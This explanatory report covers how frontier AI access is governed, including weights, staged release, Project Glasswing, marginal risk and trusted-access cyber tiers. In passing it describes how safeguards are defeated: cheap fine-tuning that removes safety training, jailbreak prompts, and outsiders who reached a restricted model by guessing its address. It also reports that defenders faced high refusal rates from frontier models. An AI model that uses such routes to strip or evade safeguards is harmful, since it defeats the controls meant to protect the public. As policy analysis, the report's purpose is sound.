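# Options for governing frontier AI models beyond release-or-withhold and open-or-closed weights

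## What lies between releasing a model and withholding it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Governing access to one means deciding who may use it, for what, under whose supervision and after which tests. Most of what developers and governments can do falls outside the two questions that public debate tends to focus on: whether a developer should release a model or withhold it, and whether it should publish the model's weights or keep them private. As early as 2021, Girish Sastry wrote in *Beyond “Release” vs. “Not Release”* of a "vast and underexplored design space of release options".

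### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a computer combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights at roughly four bits each, or more than a terabyte in total. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

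A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. Under hosted access, the user types into an app, or a program sends a request through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on the provider's computers, and only the answer comes back. The provider can log each request, cap the number of requests, block an account or quickly replace the model. If users download the model instead, they run it on machines they own or rent, and by default the developer sees none of that use. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models. Many people call them "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

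Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A law firm can use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, or a university to adapt one to a minority language. Developers also use it to install much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons, and more fine-tuning can remove that behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken safeguards by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

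Fine-tuning can also compromise the safeguards of hosted models if the provider sells it as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own API, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. OpenAI could then screen the training examples or shut down the service, but Meta could do neither for a copy of Llama on someone else's disk.

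Meta also could not get the copy back. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. A provider of a hosted model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on users to install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Private weights can also leak or be stolen, though no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

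### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) did the most to break up the choice between releasing a model and withholding it. At the time, people were debating which research outputs a laboratory should publish and which it should keep secret. Shevlane observed that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file.

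His argument for doing so starts from a weakness of selective secrecy, which is that no amount of shared know-how permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

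Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and they can be built into the model or the procedures around it. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn some away. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Both sets are possible in principle for software on a user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane considers this difficult and sees hosting the model remotely as the most natural way to provide structured access. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved customers through an API, allowing some uses, banning some and reviewing others case by case.

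Outsiders can still learn something about the workings of a hosted model. Sastry proposed handling a model's internals the way hospitals handle patient records. Researchers would submit an analysis to run remotely and receive only the results.

An obvious objection is that these arrangements concentrate power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane accepts that the worry is fair but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. Shevlane also argues that being able to download a model lets users do as they like with it, but gives them no say in how everyone else uses it. This second reply is limited, because people who want independence from a supplier may care far more about that freedom than about having a say.

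### Six levels, and their limits

Structured access is one alternative. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of six levels of access, based on releases between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
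| Hosted | Simple input and output through an app or web page | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

As access becomes more open, outside researchers can audit more, but the developer loses some control. Developers can separately choose who gets access, which is called gating, whether they host the model or let users download it. Gating is less effective for downloads because an approved user can share the file.

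Staged release differs from the other levels on the scale because it is a path through them. Mistral, a French company, released its Large 4 model this way. It opened the model as a preview for developers, cybersecurity teams and governments in early October 2026 (Slashdot, *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model*, 2026), then published the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a later version of the scale with seven levels, which has no staged level and separates plain API access from API access that includes fine-tuning.

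*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) objects that a single line from closed to open suggests that risks and benefits rise smoothly along it, which nobody has shown. The paper instead describes access by which groups (staff, auditors, governments, the public) may do what (query, inspect, fine-tune) with which parts of the model. For example, a developer could give a government laboratory the weights while giving the public a chat window, and no single point on the line would describe that arrangement.

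### Available is not the same as usable

All these schemes record what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that this information is not enough to determine who can benefit or do harm, and they measure access along three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, code documentation, the skill required, and rules on age or country. Utility covers whether the model's abilities suit the user, including which languages it supports, whether it handles images, and how much text it can take in at once.

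One comparison covered two open-weight and two closed models from early 2025. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips in a compressed form, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. The chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, before servers and electricity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, cost $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and customers needed no hardware of their own to run it. For $200,000, a customer could buy about 13 billion output tokens. In terms of the resources required, the closed model was much easier to access, at least for anyone without very heavy use or a need to keep data in-house.

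Kimi K3 repeats the pattern at a larger size. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, says the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user with sixteen H200s, which are older still, reports that vLLM failed with a memory fault while loading the weights, but that a rival program ran the model. Moonshot AI also sold hosted access to the model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists these prices beside those of its closed competitors.

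Open weights can still be useful, and still do harm, when a model is expensive to run. Other companies can host the model and rent it out. Developers can also train smaller models to imitate large ones, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. A state agency can afford the chips. The costs fall hardest on academics, small firms and amateurs, some of them malicious but most not. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a meeting of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, makes a parallel point about hosted closed models, which lose much of the safety advantage of private weights if the provider barely monitors their use.

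### Marginal risk

Judging whether one form of access is riskier than another requires a baseline. The term now in common use is "marginal risk", which comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines the marginal risk of an open-weight release as how much it increases the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow.

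Kapoor and colleagues use six steps to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because open image models run on a laptop and let non-experts do what used to take skill. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk from early 2024 models to be low.

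How risky a release looks depends on the baseline. A model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine can look harmless compared with a rival's open model of equal ability. If each developer compares its model only with the latest release, ten small increases in risk can each pass even though their sum would not have, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. Kapoor and colleagues add that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

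### The options, sorted by what they act on

Several options control who gets access. A developer can limit a model to internal use by its own staff or expand access in stages. It can offer trusted access, with fewer restrictions for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a system of this type with multiple tiers of access. Providers and governments can also withdraw a model after release.

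Other options limit what the model will do without changing who can use it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they surround hosted models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block such requests and the answers to them. Users try to get past these safeguards with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. When the weights are public, safeguards have to be built into the weights themselves and withstand fine-tuning.

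Usage monitoring means analysing how people use a hosted model to find and stop misuse, but it reduces users' privacy. Under conditional release, a developer releases a model only after it passes stated tests or has stated safeguards. The conditions may come from a government or from the developer's own safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous abilities to required safeguards. They can also apply to further training and internal use.

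The remaining option is to restrict access to chips. Training and running large models both take specialised hardware, so whoever sells it, rents it out or licenses its export has some control over people who never agreed to a provider's terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, for instance, lists caps on computing for unattested workloads (those without verified credentials) among the defences against large-scale misuse.

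In the table, "reversible" means that whoever applies the option can later change course, even if harm done in the meantime can't be undone.

| Option | What it acts on | Who can apply it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Who gets access | Developer | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Staged release | Who gets access, and to which abilities | Developer | Yes, until a stage publishes the weights |
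| Trusted access | Who gets access | Developer or hosting company | Yes, for hosted models |
| Withdrawal | Who gets access | Provider; government where the law allows | Yes for hosted models; copies of open weights remain |
| Refusal training, classifiers and usage limits on a hosted model | What the model will do | Developer or hosting company | Yes |
| Safeguards inside published weights | What the model will do | Developer, before publication | No; users may ignore later fixes |
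| Licence terms on published weights | What users may lawfully do | Developer | For later versions; hard to enforce on existing copies |
| Usage monitoring | What the provider watches | Provider; for open weights, only companies that host them | Yes |
| Conditional release | What the developer must show first | Developer; government | Yes, until publication of the weights |
| Conditions on training and internal use | What the developer must show first | Developer; government | Yes |
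| Government review before release | What the developer must show first | Government, with the developer's cooperation or under law | Yes, until publication of the weights |
| Controls on computing power | Who holds the chips | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | Yes for rented computing; difficult for chips already sold |
| Unrestricted publication of weights | Who gets access, and what they can change | Developer | No |

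## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

A staged release can start with a small group of users or with a weaker version of the model. The delay before full access lets the developer see how people use the model and fix problems while few people have it. It also gives everyone who would have to cope with misuse time to prepare. Solaiman notes that nobody has set a standard length for the stages, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer may learn enough from early use in a month, while the people who must defend themselves against misuse need a year.

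### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned the stages from the start. According to MIT Technology Review, it moved from withholding the full model to a "staged release" only in May.

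During those nine months OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign that they were building anything. But governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe, according to the report.

OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger versions, and its August follow-up included some early results. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped select the samples. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%.

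OpenAI said the research on persuasive text made it more cautious, but it released the full GPT-2 model three months later. It had seen little misuse, and withholding the model no longer offered much protection. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy, but students at Brown University published a similar model.

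Solaiman and colleagues recommend that laboratories talk to each other before publishing, because OpenAI had not known in February how soon other laboratories would have a similar model. They also suggest vetting a partner once for several models, since each sharing agreement had taken long negotiation. They warn that every added partner makes a leak more likely.

It's hard to say whether the nine-month delay did any good, because one would expect little misuse both if the delay worked and if GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

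### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, held back Claude Mythos Preview because of a more specific danger. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that the GPT-2 delay was a general precaution, whereas releasing Mythos Preview could have given anyone with a credit card ways to break into most of the world's software.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash, control or steal from a computer, and at writing exploits, programs that use those flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that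 let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Mythos Preview improved even more at writing exploits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's account of a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

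Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Its staff had used an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. On 7 April it opened access, for cybersecurity work only, to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open source security groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

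The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' total yet, because the software industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out.

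On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many rival companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

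Glasswing served the second purpose of staging much better than the first. A few hundred vetted organisations whose terms allow only cybersecurity work behave very differently from the general public, so Anthropic could learn little from them about how criminals would try to misuse the model. It planned to get some of that experience by trying out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

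The clearest evidence on what defenders did with their extra time comes from open source software. Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical.

A person then had to check each one. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 by reproducing the problem, judging how serious it was and looking for an existing fix. Of those 1,752, they found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the same share of the rest were high or critical, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 such flaws.

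Anthropic then had to tell each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, about the flaws. It had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some of the 530 came from outside the 1,094, because certain maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. First, many reports were recent and still well inside the 90-day window. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count may be too low. Third, maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a data-transfer tool built into many devices, was already spending hours a day on security reports before Glasswing began, according to a comment that Willison quotes. He added that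 many of the reports were very good, so he couldn't ignore them.

A developer can speed up the search for vulnerabilities by renting more computers, but checking and patching them takes the time of people who know the code. The delay is much shorter when a company repairs its own software, because it doesn't have to convince an outside maintainer that the problem is real or wait for a volunteer to have time. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

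Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 530 and 75. They should instead be compared with a count from the same day in May, which Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the current version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

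| Flaws of all severities in open source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic added between six and seven reports for every new patch. The 90-day window also no longer explains much. It had closed by late August for everything reported by 22 May, and even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only about 40% of them. Some of those reports may no longer be counted, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company later removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals.

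An outside check in late summer was less favorable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. At curl, Stenberg's team confirmed only one of five reported vulnerabilities. Severity ratings depend on context that a model may lack, such as whether anyone can reach the faulty code, so the count of 6,202 probably overstates the danger. These errors also add to the maintainers' work.

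A patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation. Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while, since it shows them where the flaw was. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that publishing a patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint". His group and two others concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. A head start of a few months therefore most helps large companies that can repair and update their own systems quickly.

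### How the first stage ended

In April, Anthropic said it would release the model more widely only once it had safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the partners' new Mythos 5, but with more safeguards.

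The change was less sudden than the one-week interval suggests, because Anthropic had said in late May that a release was weeks away, and outside testers had by then spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company still went from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic itself both set the condition for release and decided that it had been met.

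The condition also did not require any patches. The first stage lasted nine weeks, less than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw, and most of the reported flaws in open source software were still unpatched when it ended. Releasing the model publicly at that point is defensible if the safeguards hold, because defenders keep most of their lead when the model refuses to write exploits. If the safeguards fail, attackers can use the model to exploit the flaws that remain.

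### Who gets in, and who decides

All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. Even within the United States, access was uneven, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had none two weeks after the launch (Tech Brew, 2026). The June group was more international. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, two other South Korean companies, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported members, and says the countries involved work closely with the United States. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* adds that Anthropic named neither the new partners nor their countries, so outsiders can't tell which governments asked for access and didn't get it.

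This selection follows from how Anthropic described the project in its April announcement, where it wrote of securing the United States and its allies and keeping their lead in AI. A government outside that group has reason to worry, because the model that helps its rivals find flaws in their own systems could also find flaws in that government's systems.

Anthropic's case for starting small relies on many organisations using the same software. A repaired Linux kernel protects a clinic in Bolivia as well as a bank in New York, if the clinic installs the update. This is a good argument for starting with the most widely used code, but it does not apply to software that only one hospital or ministry runs. The users who install updates late are also often small organisations that have no access to the model.

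Anthropic has since tried to reach small defenders indirectly. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security would run on Mythos 5 and that other security companies would build the model into their products. Users get a list of flaws or a suggested patch but can't ask the model for an exploit. This is a sensible way to serve small defenders, though at first only business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use the model in Claude Security. The company also set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help volunteer maintainers. The credits buy more computing, which may well speed up the writing of patches, but they don't pay maintainers to review those patches.

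A related complaint is that the developer chooses which companies gain an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that access to models has joined talent and data as a source of advantage in the security business, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which compete with security companies that had to wait. Anthropic benefits too, since partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

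Anthropic can answer that somebody has to choose who gets early access, and that the number of people an attack would harm is a reasonable criterion. But the company applies the criterion itself and publishes no list that would let others check how it does so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests giving the choice to a neutral "staged release board" instead of developers. This would also protect testers, who might otherwise keep quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing their access. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term, but in August the company was still adding partners in collaboration with the US government.

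### Warnings as marketing

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it. Some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 delay as a publicity stunt. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a similar view of Glasswing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "a fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details.

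Some of the details can be checked, however. Willison, an independent developer who agrees that such warnings build buzz, looked up the OpenBSD fix and found that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old. He considered the restriction a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each open source finding before it reveals the contents, so anyone can later confirm the company hasn't altered the record.

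Schneier's criticism of the totals is better supported than his claim that other models are just as good. Garrity's mismatched numbers support the criticism, and readers cannot yet verify the 10,000 flaws reported by the partners. Schneier offers no test results for his claim about other models, while Anthropic cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A warning can be true even if the company profits from it, so whether outsiders can check it matters more in practice than the profit. With Glasswing, they can check parts of it.

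### Leaks

Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed on its first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel got into the model on 7 April, apparently by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. According to Fortune (2026), the group knew about Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the problem reached beyond the contractor's systems.

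A leak of this kind does less damage than a leak of weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days. As far as anyone has reported, the Discord group never held the Mythos weights, so Anthropic could lock the group out. But Anthropic first had to notice the group's access, which reportedly lasted two weeks.

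The 2019 warning that more partners mean more leaks applies to Glasswing, which grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards before giving them the model. But the April intruders got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and a rule for partners would not have covered that supplier.

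## Can risky abilities be given only to verified users?

Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing itself, but far more people defend computers for a living, many at organisations too small for an AI company to notice. Trusted access lets them apply for looser safeguards, while everyone else keeps the standard version.

### The dual-use problem

A hospital's security engineer might ask a model to write a working exploit for a flaw that a software company announced last week, so that she can run it on the hospital's own server and see whether the patch worked. A criminal who wants to break into hospitals that haven't installed the patch could make the same request, word for word. Knowledge like this is called dual-use because the same answer serves both people.

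A provider that sees only the text of a request must either help both the defender and the criminal or refuse both. Asking for a reason doesn't help, because the criminal can invent a plausible one. Providers have mostly leaned towards refusing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. To tell the two apart, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, much as a bank must identify its customers before it moves their money.

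### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Users OpenAI had vetted got the same model with fewer refusals, for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which they could use for penetration testing and red teaming (attacks that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses). OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

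OpenAI illustrated the access levels with one example. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help find vulnerable copies of the software instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asked to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on a local server.

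OpenAI said it would still block vetted users from stealing passwords and other credentials, using techniques to hide in a system or keep access to it, deploying malware, and attacking third parties' systems. The ban on attacking third parties is hard to enforce from the text alone. Nothing in the published example showed that the user owned the live website, so OpenAI had to rely on its earlier vetting, limits on the approved use, and monitoring.

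Anyone who takes over a vetted account also gets its privileges. From 1 June, OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login (phishing uses a fake sign-in page to capture a password). Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, OpenAI had expanded the program to thousands of individuals and organisations, and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

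### Daybreak

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of Daybreak, its suite of security products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer guardrails, the checks around the model that screen requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits.

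OpenAI then measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its guardrails and 2.0% without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the guardrails made almost no difference because the model had learned in training to refuse these requests, so OpenAI had to train a different model for the people who do this work.

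OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability Critical under its own safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first offered it only to selected Red customers.

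Access has become narrower as the models have improved. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, according to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak. Blue also no longer reduces the safeguards on the newest general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red. Even approved users start with the standard safeguards and have to switch on the reduced ones.

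### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's public Fable 5 and the Mythos 5 used by its Glasswing partners differ only in their safeguards. When classifiers around Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any switch. For the Glasswing partners, Anthropic lifted only the cyber safeguards.

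This arrangement lets Anthropic open one field to a user while keeping another closed, without training a separate model for each group. But anyone who got past the safeguards on Fable 5 would have the abilities of Mythos 5. OpenAI trained extra skills into a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, so someone who got past the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol would still lack them.

Anthropic kept the pairing in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with Mythos still limited to vetted partners, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. Until October, Anthropic's program for verifying security professionals offered a single level of access to the company's less powerful models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An independent researcher with a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, and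 Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

In May, CyberScoop contrasted OpenAI's relatively open program with Anthropic's tight control of Mythos. For individuals, that contrast has since roughly reversed. A freelance bug hunter can now apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model, but not on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models.

| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
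|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals, on models up to GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing; fewer refusals on newer models; GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
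| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Some requests have so little legitimate use that Anthropic doesn't unlock them for anyone. Cycode, a security company in the program, gives ransomware code and mass data theft as examples. The current rules for every tier also ban extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and physical damage.

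### What a provider has to establish

A provider needs to know who the user is, which organisation they work for, what they want the model for, and whether they have authority over the system they want to attack.

Identity is the easiest thing to check about a user. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These checks deter ordinary criminals more than they deter intelligence services.

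Checking an organisation takes more work but relies on records that already exist. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence in public registries that it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

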